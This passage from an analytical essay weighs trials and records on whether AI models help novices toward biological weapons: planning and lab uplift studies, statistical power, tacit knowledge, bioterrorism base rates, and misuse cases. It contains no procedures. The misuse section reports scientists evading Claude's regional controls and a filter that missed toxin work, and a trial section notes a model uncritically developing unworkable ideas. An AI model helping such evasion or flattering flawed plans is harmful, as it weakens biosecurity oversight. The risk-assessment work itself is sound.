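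Peppin and colleagues were right that the evidence was thin, but they went too far in concluding that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk. Trials this small could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their other main argument, which still applies to newer trials, was that researchers should study all the steps leading to an attack, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, because better information may change little if another step remains too hard.

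RAND soon published a very different view. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from examples that models could already guide a motivated user. Examples alone can't measure uplift, because that requires a comparison with a control group.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic compared plans written with and without help from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 contract workers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed marking scheme.

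The control group scored 25 percent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Dividing the unrounded scores by the control group's gives ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. According to the technical primer *Claude 4*, Anthropic had set a threshold ratio of 2.8, which corresponds to a score of about 70 percent. Opus 4 fell just short, but Anthropic considered the result close enough to justify stronger safeguards.

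That ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. In the table below, the Opus 4 group's score stays at 63 percent and only the control group's score changes.

| Control group's score | Ratio for the Opus 4 group | Score needed to reach 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.2 | 42% |
| 20% | 3.2 | 56% |
| 25% (actual) | 2.5 | 70% |
| 30% | 2.1 | 84% |
| 38% | 1.7 | 106% (impossible) |

If the control group had scored 20 percent, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have put the model over the threshold. If the control group had scored 36 percent or more, no model could have reached the threshold, even if everyone using it had written a perfect plan. A few unusually good or bad participants could change the score of a group of ten by that much.

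The primer reports both the control score and the Opus 4 score with an uncertainty of plus or minus 13 percentage points. If that is the 95 percent margin of error of each average, the true ratio between the scores could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4. If it is instead the spread of individual scores, the range narrows to about 1.8 to 3.6. Both ranges include the threshold of 2.8, so the trial could not show whether Opus 4 was above or below it.

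Anthropic's trial gave much clearer evidence than RAND's that the model helped. The two averages were 38 points apart, and the gap is still about 20 points after allowing for the wider margin of error. Anthropic presented this as an update to RAND's result, since models had improved greatly between 2023 and 2025. Better models probably explain much of the change, but RAND had also left the safeguards on and tested teams of researchers over several weeks. The two trials differ in too many ways to tell how much of the change came from the models.

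Graders give marks for each correct part of a plan, but a single critical failure can ruin the whole plan, so a score of 63 percent doesn't mean a 63 percent chance of success. Participants with Claude made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group, but everyone made some. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that both models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

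The Future of Life Institute compared seven leading developers in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial 18 months earlier. Anthropic therefore could not check its results against comparable ones from its main rivals.

### Beginners with AI against experts without it

The February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, covered a much wider range of problems. Its 57 novices worked on tasks from eight biology benchmarks, including VCT, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those in the AI group could use several leading models from the first half of 2025 and compare the models' answers.

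In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as those with only the internet. The paper reported 4.16 times, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the rise in accuracy. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The control group's accuracy was about 5 percent after statistical adjustment, which gives odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18 percent, and the interval corresponds to accuracies from 12 to 27 percent. Novices with AI still got most answers wrong, partly because several tests were marked strictly.

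Expert scores were available for four of the tests, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. On VCT, the novices with AI scored 27.7 percent, against 5.1 percent for the control group and 22.2 percent for expert virologists. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3 percent and the experts 31.0 percent. The experts scored higher in routine molecular biology, at 32.5 percent to 25.3 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the results don't show that a novice with AI would beat an expert who also had it.

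AI gave no advantage on one long virology problem, where the control group scored 58.2 percent and the AI group 53.4 percent. Both groups had received the key paper, so they had less to search for. If that explains the result, AI's benefit on other tasks came partly from helping people find the right source rather than understand it. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

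Models working alone often did better than the people using them. In routine molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 percent alone, while novices using AI scored 25.3 percent. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. People who can't recognise a correct answer may replace it with a wrong one. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where novices using AI scored 27.8 percent and the best model scored 21.1 percent. That result is less reliable because some participants had found the questions online.

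Because of this gap, uplift could grow as people learn when to trust the models, even if the models themselves don't improve. A trial's results therefore depend on its participants' skill with AI as well as the model's ability. Scale AI noted in its summary of the study that the advantage often grew as people spent longer on a task, so short trials may underestimate what a patient user could achieve.

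Participants in both groups were overconfident. When people with AI said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the control group. In real laboratory work, someone who is sure of a wrong answer may waste weeks on it.

The study had 57 participants, but only ten, all from outside science and engineering, answered most of the written questions, switching between working with AI and without it. The other 47 could program and usually did one coding task each. Some participants had experience testing language models, which an ordinary beginner would lack.

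### Results from 2026

Anthropic ran two more trials before announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The participants were biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence, so the results are weak evidence about novices. The first task was to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure within 16 hours. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would ruin the whole procedure.

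| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 users (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 users | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview users | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

People using Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six with only the internet. Even their best protocol had two critical failures, so nobody produced one that would have worked. The model again did about as well alone as with a biologist's help. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those written with the older Opus 4.5. This may be due to chance, or to the Opus 4.5 users being able to spread their work over four days instead of three. Differences of about one failure are therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

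Anthropic would have considered the result notable if participants had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. An average of 4.3 failures out of 18 means getting each critical point right about 76 percent of the time. If the points were independent, the chance of getting all 18 right would be 0.76^18, or about 0.7 percent. At 1.8 failures, it would be 0.9^18, or 15 percent. Real mistakes are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show how a model could improve for years while almost every plan still failed, and how a moderate further improvement could then produce many more complete plans.

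In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours on a more open-ended planning task. Expert graders judged none of the plans to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they saw no clear advance over earlier models. They noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it. A novice would be especially likely to miss such an error. One of the experts who separately tested the model similarly warned that it may seem most helpful on subjects the user knows least about, because the user can't see its mistakes there.

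### What a written plan leaves out

Scoring a written plan does not measure its author's access to materials, hands-on skill or persistence. Anthropic wrote that a participant in the Mythos Preview trial who wrote a perfect protocol would still face a significant gap between writing it and carrying it out, because the procedure is difficult even for experts.

The control group in OpenAI's study found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI had expected, yet biological terrorism has remained rare. OpenAI concluded that the main obstacle was more likely to be access to a laboratory or practical expertise than information. If so, a model could greatly improve people's written plans without enabling many more of them to carry out an attack.

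The trials were short, which could bias the results either way. Even RAND's seven-week exercise allowed each person only 80 hours, and most participants elsewhere had a few hours or days. A real attacker could spend months correcting a plan and learning to use a model well, which the trials would miss. But the attacker would also have to persist through months of failed experiments, while a participant in a planning trial never finds out that a step has failed. Researchers have to test beginners in a laboratory to see whether a model can help them recover from failures.

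## Measuring how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory

In a laboratory trial, beginners do the physical work themselves, with or without an AI model, and researchers test what they produce. These trials are slow and expensive, so there are few. The public evidence comes mainly from two pilots with ten or fewer participants and one large trial with 153.

### Two small pilots

In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory work, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence that Claude improved performance, but both groups did surprisingly well on every task, which left little room for improvement. Success on such basic tasks is also weak evidence of ability to do harder work. Anthropic tentatively concluded that tacit knowledge may hold beginners back less than many people had suggested. It then helped pay for a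 larger study.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The participants were ten of the laboratory's own employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Everyone attempted the same harmless three-day task and could try it twice.

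| Result | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Passed the final laboratory check | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

These results are consistent with AI helping, but nearly as consistent with chance. If o1 made no difference, the AI group would still do at least this much better on the first attempt about a quarter of the time. Even four successes out of five against one out of five would not have met the usual standard for statistical significance.

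The staff also helped participants who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another question to the model. This let the researchers watch people at as many stages as possible, but it probably raised both groups' success rates, and an attacker working alone wouldn't have this help.

Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more from watching the participants than from counting successes. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a model that could see and speak, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but its answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed people down.

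They concluded that a good trial needs a task that almost nobody can finish without AI. That works well if AI has a large effect, but if the effect is modest, so few people finish in either group that researchers have too few successes to compare, as happened in the next trial.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit research organisation, ran the large trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between late June and late August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant kinds of work. About four in five were undergraduates and half studied a biological science, so many knew some biology but had little laboratory practice. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control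 group.

The trial had 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in total. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks of increasing difficulty. The tasks used low-risk materials and stood in for skills used in work with viruses. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method, choose what they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as time allowed but could not study between sessions or ask other people for help.

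The AI group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. At the start, the models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in August. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group. Four of its members still reported using them occasionally, but excluding those four did not change any conclusion.

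To guard against bias, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began and finished their analysis plan before they knew which participants had AI. Two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work together, so the assessors could not tell which group a sample came from. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the sessions ended, because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark. They did this before learning who had AI, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one group.

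Part of the money came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### What the participants achieved

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, labelled A, B and C below. Four of the 77 people with AI did, compared with five of the 76 without it. The *risk ratio*, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

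| Task | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Core task A | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Core task B | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Core task C | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Extension task | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1, which means no difference. The best evidence of a benefit comes from core task A. People with AI completed it about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with AI passed, against 63 percent of those without it, a statistically significant difference. But this comparison leaves out everyone who dropped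 out, and the two groups may have dropped out for different reasons. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one significant result is weaker evidence than it would be if it came from a single planned test.

Success was concentrated in a few people, and those who passed one difficult task were more likely to pass another. Participants had to pass core task A before attempting core task C, and 18 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the control group passed task C. Between 5 and 7 percent of each group completed all three core tasks, compared with the 2 to 3 percent expected if passing core task B were unrelated to passing the other two. On core task A, people who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed, but heavier AI use was not clearly linked to success. Aptitude may therefore have mattered more than how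 much someone used a model, although the trial was not designed to compare the two.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

The interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or making it more than two and a half times as high. The result therefore doesn't prove that AI didn't help.

The interval is wide because only nine people completed the core sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. If two more people with AI had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and AI would have seemed slightly helpful.

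Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting about 19 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Only 6.6 percent of the control group did. They calculated that, at that rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate to about 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17 percent. So even if AI had nearly doubled the number of people who finished, the researchers would probably have found no significant difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, they would have needed more than 300 people in each group.

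The trial is much better at ruling out a very large effect than a small one. The 95 percent interval for AI's effect runs from about 10 fewer finishers in every 100 people to about 7 more. If mid-2025 models had enabled most beginners to complete the sequence, the trial would almost certainly have shown it. Experts had expected AI to help more than it did in the trial.

To get more information from the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86 percent probability that AI helped at all. For the core sequence, they estimated that AI made success 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

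These estimates are more informative than a count of nine finishers, but they depend on more assumptions. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, and the model assumes that the tasks have enough in common that results on one are evidence about results on another. The best reading of the data is that AI helped modestly, but it may not have helped at all.

### How far people got before they failed

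In a completion rate, a participant who fails at the last step of a task counts the same as one who never started. To distinguish them, Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The AI group was ahead at every step except the last step of core task B.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 22 steps are not independent. The same people appear at every step, and nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to last. When the researchers analysed how far each person got, they put the probability that AI helped at between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. Before the trial, they had also chosen one intermediate milestone for each task. The AI group reached it more often in three of the four tasks and equally often in core task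 C, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

AI seems to have helped most at the beginning, when a novice has to understand the goal and find a method. In core task B, for instance, people with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the control group, but they were no quicker to ask for the right ones because the models often gave them wrong answers.

Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show a beginner what a movement or a healthy sample looks like, which is hard to describe in words. The models could examine photographs, but 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded one.

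As in the computer-based trials, uplift could grow as people learn to use AI better. But extra practice alone may not be enough, because the heaviest AI users in this trial did no better on core task A than the lightest users.

The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything. They never had to combine the core tasks into one project, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. Passing all three therefore showed that a person had three useful skills, but not that they could make a weapon. In other ways the trial was harder than real life, because an attacker could take longer than 156 hours, study at home and perhaps ask other people for advice.

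### Was the problem in the hands or in the advice?

Core task B was the only one on which people with AI did worse than the control group. It began with a choice that participants could make entirely at a computer, followed by work at the laboratory bench. Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 people in the AI group requested materials for the task and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56, about 21 percent, went on to succeed at the bench. It looked as though the models had helped enough with the choice, and most of the novices had then failed for lack of manual skill.

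SecureBio and RAND re-examined this result by reading participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They found that many of those 56 people had asked for several options at once, including the right ones, and had then used the wrong ones at the bench.

Rodriguez and colleagues therefore counted what each person had used in their last attempt:

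- 60 people in the AI group requested materials.
- 27 of them used the wrong options, which left 33.
- 4 of those 33 combined the right options with a method that could not work, which left 29.
- 12 of those 29 succeeded.

The success rate among people who had made workable choices was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41 percent, about twice the original figure. Just over half of the 60 had made a choice that would have ruined their final attempt however skilled they were at lab work. As Rodriguez and colleagues point out, the models should have been good at this part of the task because it required no physical work.

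The original figures made the novices' manual skills look worse than they were, and the new count corrects that misreading. It also suggests that better models could help novices more, which is hopeful or worrying depending on the user, because developers can improve a model's advice much faster than a novice can gain years of experience. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that trials with newer models could find greater uplift.

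Even among the 29 people who made workable choices, 17 failed, and the 41 percent success rate is quite uncertain. With so few people, the 95 percent interval runs from about 26 to 59 percent. Those who made workable choices may also have been more careful or more able than the others, in which case they would have done better at the bench too. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done with the right choices, and say only that the rate "could be as high as" 41 percent.

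If the 41 percent rate had applied to all 60 people who requested materials, about 25 would have completed core task B instead of 12. But completing the core sequence also required core task C, which only 14 people in the AI group completed. So even if perfect advice had got everyone through core task B, at most 18 percent of the AI group could have completed the core sequence, unless the time they saved had also helped them with core task C. That would still be well above the control group's 7 percent.

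The new count also covers only the AI group. The control group faced the same choice without a model, and 14 of its members completed the task. Better advice would have raised the AI group's success rate, but to estimate how much AI helps with the hands-on lab work, we would also need to know how many people in the control group made a workable choice.

Testing a newer model on a past participant's questions shows whether the model now answers correctly, but not what the participant would have done with the answer. The participant might have ignored it, as some novices do, or failed at a later step. The reanalysis is a strong reason to repeat the trial with newer models, but we can't predict the result from it.

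### The missing trial of 2026 models

The Active Site trial took place just as Amodei's forecast window opened. No laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026 appears to have been published, so the best evidence about beginners in a laboratory comes from the start of the window. Reflection AI wrote in November 2026 that its own laboratory trials were at an early stage. The human trial it had completed compared written plans, which nobody tested in a laboratory.

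One reason for the gap is time. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, that four people worked on the trial for more than a year and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. A company usually has only a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so it can't run an eight-week trial on each one.

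Money was less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT benchmark and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. Righetti suggests running a large trial about every six months and using benchmarks to track new models in between. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly proposed using a large trial to find the exact points where AI helps or misleads people, then turning those points into a test for every new model. The reanalysis of core task B is a small example of this approach.

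OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in November 2026 in which a model has to interpret raw results from routine experiments. These tasks are closer to everyday laboratory work than older benchmarks, which tend to use tidy charts and images from published papers. People in a laboratory also deal with failed experiments and conflicting observations, so the new test should give a better idea of whether a model can help someone understand a failure. Like other benchmarks, though, it does not involve a novice.

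Active Site has measured how well novices do without AI, which specialists had argued about for years, so a future trial will be easier to interpret. If a new trial found that AI raised the completion rate by 15 percentage points, Righetti thinks policymakers would now have a better idea of what that meant. On the Active Site tasks, that increase would take the rate from about 7 percent to about 22 percent.

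### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many who doubt Amodei's forecast think hands-on skill will remain the main barrier. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from a mentor who works beside them, and that reading cannot replace this. Sceptics also argue that a written method rarely works unchanged in a new laboratory, because equipment and supplies differ and somebody has to notice which differences matter. A model that gives perfect general instructions might still fail to identify what is wrong in its user's laboratory.

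SecureBio does not consider this reassuring. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argued that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn simple manual skills in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure in the right order or to recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to a new setting or to diagnose a failure that nobody has described before can take years.

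They think that only the last few of these skills are serious barriers, and that a person might not need them to cause harm. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that thousands of students, including teenagers, take part in an annual biological engineering competition. They argue that if so many people can learn basic laboratory skills, society should not count on inexperience to protect it.

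The number of graduates shows that many people can learn these skills from teachers, who correct their mistakes before these become habits. Olvera considers this kind of mentoring necessary. The figures do not show that people can learn the skills alone with a chatbot.

The Active Site trial is better evidence because nobody taught the participants, and its results on core task A support SecureBio's view. On that task, 55 percent of the control group passed without a teacher or AI model, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor and have to judge by eye whether it is going well. Anthropic's pilot, in which everyone did well on basic work, suggests the same thing. On core task B, wrong advice also held novices back, which is a separate problem from lacking tacit knowledge.

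Core task C is harder to explain in this way. More than four-fifths of each group failed to complete it, and only 9 of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, despite having a well-equipped laboratory. SecureBio could reply that participants ran out of time, since 156 hours is only about four full working weeks and it estimates that some of these skills take months. A longer trial would help to settle this, because many more people in both groups should succeed over the months if SecureBio is right, whereas success rates should level off if mentoring is essential.

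Evidence about the models themselves gives the sceptics some support. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests how well models reason about real laboratory procedures. Models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental results, but worse when the answer depended on tacit knowledge or on knowing which approach an expert would consider best. Trained scientists also use AI a great deal but seem to get less help from it with physical work in the laboratory, according to a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall reported on in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

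Automation might eventually make some manual skills unnecessary. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes three experiments in which instructions written by an OpenAI model successfully directed a laboratory robot. But someone still has to obtain the robot, set it up and notice when it goes wrong, and the trials with novices did not test any of this.

SecureBio's argument also complicates Amodei's forecast. If beginners can pick up basic laboratory skills in a few weeks without AI, then AI can add little at that stage, just as it added nothing measurable in Anthropic's pilot. The uplift would have to come from harder parts of the work, such as choosing an approach or working out why an experiment failed. And if inexperience is a weak barrier, it has long been one, so something else must help explain why biological attacks have been so rare.

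The trials so far support SecureBio's claim that basic skills are easier to learn than many people assumed. They also suggest that inexperience still matters, because most beginners failed even under favourable conditions. But a failure rate of about 94% protects the public only if few beginners try.

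## Judging who would try, from history and recorded misuse

The people in the trials attempted difficult biology because researchers asked them to. An attacker needs a motive of their own and has to persist despite the expense, failed experiments and risk of arrest. So the number of attackers need not rise in proportion to the number of people capable of an attack.

Suppose AI makes ten times as many people capable of a large-scale biological attack. If the newly capable people are a tenth as likely to attempt one as those already capable, the number of attackers roughly doubles. If they are ten times as likely, it rises about 90-fold. The second case is more plausible if Amodei is right that people with the necessary training have rarely wanted to kill at random. The evidence for or against his view comes from past attacks and from records of how people have used AI.

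### Few attacks and few deaths

The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019. Only 38 of them, about one in 5,000, involved biological weapons, according to *Going Viral*, an analysis published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper, used a separate count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year. Many of the recorded events were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. The only deadly incident among the 42 was the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people. The count also included 24 biocrimes, which usually have a personal motive such as revenge or money. These caused one recorded death.

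In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious movement deliberately caused an outbreak of food poisoning in an Oregon town. About 750 people fell ill, but nobody died. Turner, Marinconz and Shimp (2025), in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, describe it as one of the largest such incidents in US history and stress that a small, motivated group with limited resources can do a lot of harm. Still, the attack was very far from the mass killing that Amodei's forecast brings to mind.

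These counts depend on what their compilers include. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* explains that one of the main databases of attacks by non-state groups draws only on public sources and leaves out crimes without an ideological motive. The database therefore misses any plot that a security service stopped and kept secret. Leaving out ordinary crime could also exclude the most capable people in the record. The Asymmetric Threats Analysis Center's *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025) concluded that sophisticated biological efforts outside governments are extremely uncommon and limited to criminal activity involving insiders.

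### Competing explanations for the rarity

Biological attacks may have been rare because would-be attackers didn't know how to carry them out. The Asymmetric Threats Analysis Center found that violent non-state groups generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. The anthrax letters fit this explanation, because the FBI concluded that their sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. If lack of skill is the main reason, the small number of past attacks is little reassurance, since AI might supply the skills that earlier attackers lacked.

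It may be that few attackers want a biological weapon. Guns and bombs are easier to get, work at once and can be aimed. If most violent people prefer them for these reasons, better biology advice will change little. But interest depends partly on skill, because people seldom plan to use a weapon they believe they can't make. A chatbot that made a biological weapon seem achievable could create new interest, even if its advice was wrong and most of the resulting attempts failed.

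Some groups with both interest and trained members have still failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with science degrees, and it tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. Those efforts caused no known deaths, though the cult later killed people in the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent. Secrecy makes it hard for such a group to consult outsiders, and members may be afraid to tell a leader that the work is going badly. A chatbot can't remove distrust within a group, but it might let one or two people do work that once required a team, which would make organisational problems less of an obstacle.

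The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations. AI matters most if lack of skill was the barrier and least if lack of interest was, and it could either help or hinder organisations. Failed plots could help to tell these explanations apart. A group that gave up after months of unsuccessful experiments probably lacked skill, whereas one that soon switched to explosives probably lacked interest. The Asymmetric Threats Analysis Center suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. However, there are few cases, and *Going Viral* cautions that even a classification of bioterrorism has only a limited factual basis. Lack of skill has the best direct support, but the record doesn't show how many people would try if skill were no longer a barrier.

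### The scientists in Anthropic's misuse report

Records of AI use offer more recent evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, described five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The report as a whole covered activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic believed that no private company had published evidence of this kind before. It withheld the names of the people, institutions, countries and biological agents involved.

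| Who used Claude | General kind of work | Claude's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military ties | A grant application for research that would alter a virus | A filter blocked the application; Claude later helped edit related documents |
| A researcher working over several weeks | Planning and analysing virus research | Mostly clerical help, from Anthropic's weakest models |
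| A customer of an unauthorised reseller | A grant application for virus research | Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Cataloguing and designing molecules based on venoms, with a medical aim | Help that went largely unblocked |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesigning toxins on a computer, with largely medical aims | Help that went largely unblocked |

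The users were working scientists, and all of them had got around Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use Claude. In the first case, Anthropic's automated filter blocked the grant application in May 2026, and the company found the platform when it investigated. The filter played little part in the two cases about venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. The company banned those accounts for breaking its regional rules rather than for the content of their work.

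Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company told the New York Times it could not determine whether the research had a legitimate or harmful purpose. The work was dual-use, but some details raised suspicion. The platform's grant application described work at a military research institute, and the scientist redesigning toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. But a scientist might be vague to protect unpublished work, and military institutes also do defensive research.

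Even the scientists may not know that their work is for weapons. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A company reading such a researcher's conversations would find sincere statements of peaceful intent.

Two former US officials who reviewed the report before publication went further than Anthropic. Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence programmes at the Pentagon, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world support for the concern that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. The published details show that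 scientists with links to foreign states hid where they were to use Claude, but not that any of them was developing a weapon.

The cases are also weak evidence that AI will let many more people carry out biological attacks. The people in all five cases already had scientific training, and several had institutions behind them. If Claude made their work faster, it strengthened existing programmes rather than creating new attackers. Anthropic chose the cases to illustrate difficult judgements, so others may exist, but it also said that the report contained the most notable and novel misuse it had found, which would surely have included a novice who had made real progress towards a biological weapon.

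To put the cases in proportion, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm. The company took its findings as evidence that state-linked scientists routinely evade its controls, but not of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

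### The warning from MI5

A month later, in his annual speech on 13 October 2026, the head of Britain's domestic security service, Ken McCallum, said his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists developing biological weapons or even creating new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reported that he worried "comparatively low sophistication actors" might become more capable if governments failed to put effective limits on the technology. His warning is close to Amodei's forecast, which also depends on safeguards.

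McCallum also said that the danger had not yet been realised. The misuse MI5 had caught was more conventional. Reuters reported that potential attackers had used AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, and neither news organisation reported a biological plot. The known cases show that people planning violence do turn to AI, which makes it harder to argue that they would never think of using it. They also fit the view that such people mostly prefer familiar weapons.

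MI5 sees intelligence that the public can't, and it may know of biological plots that it can't discuss, so its concern deserves some weight. But outsiders can't check a warning based on secret evidence, just as they couldn't check Anthropic's in 2023, and a security service has reason to prepare for the worst case even when it is unlikely. According to EconoTimes, MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the UK AI Security Institute and other agencies. If the centre publishes even general findings about the cases it sees, outsiders could have some of the evidence they now lack.

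### Whether help to experts matters more than help to novices

McCallum's concern was unsophisticated attackers, while the people Anthropic caught were scientists. Specialists in biosecurity disagree about which group to worry about more.

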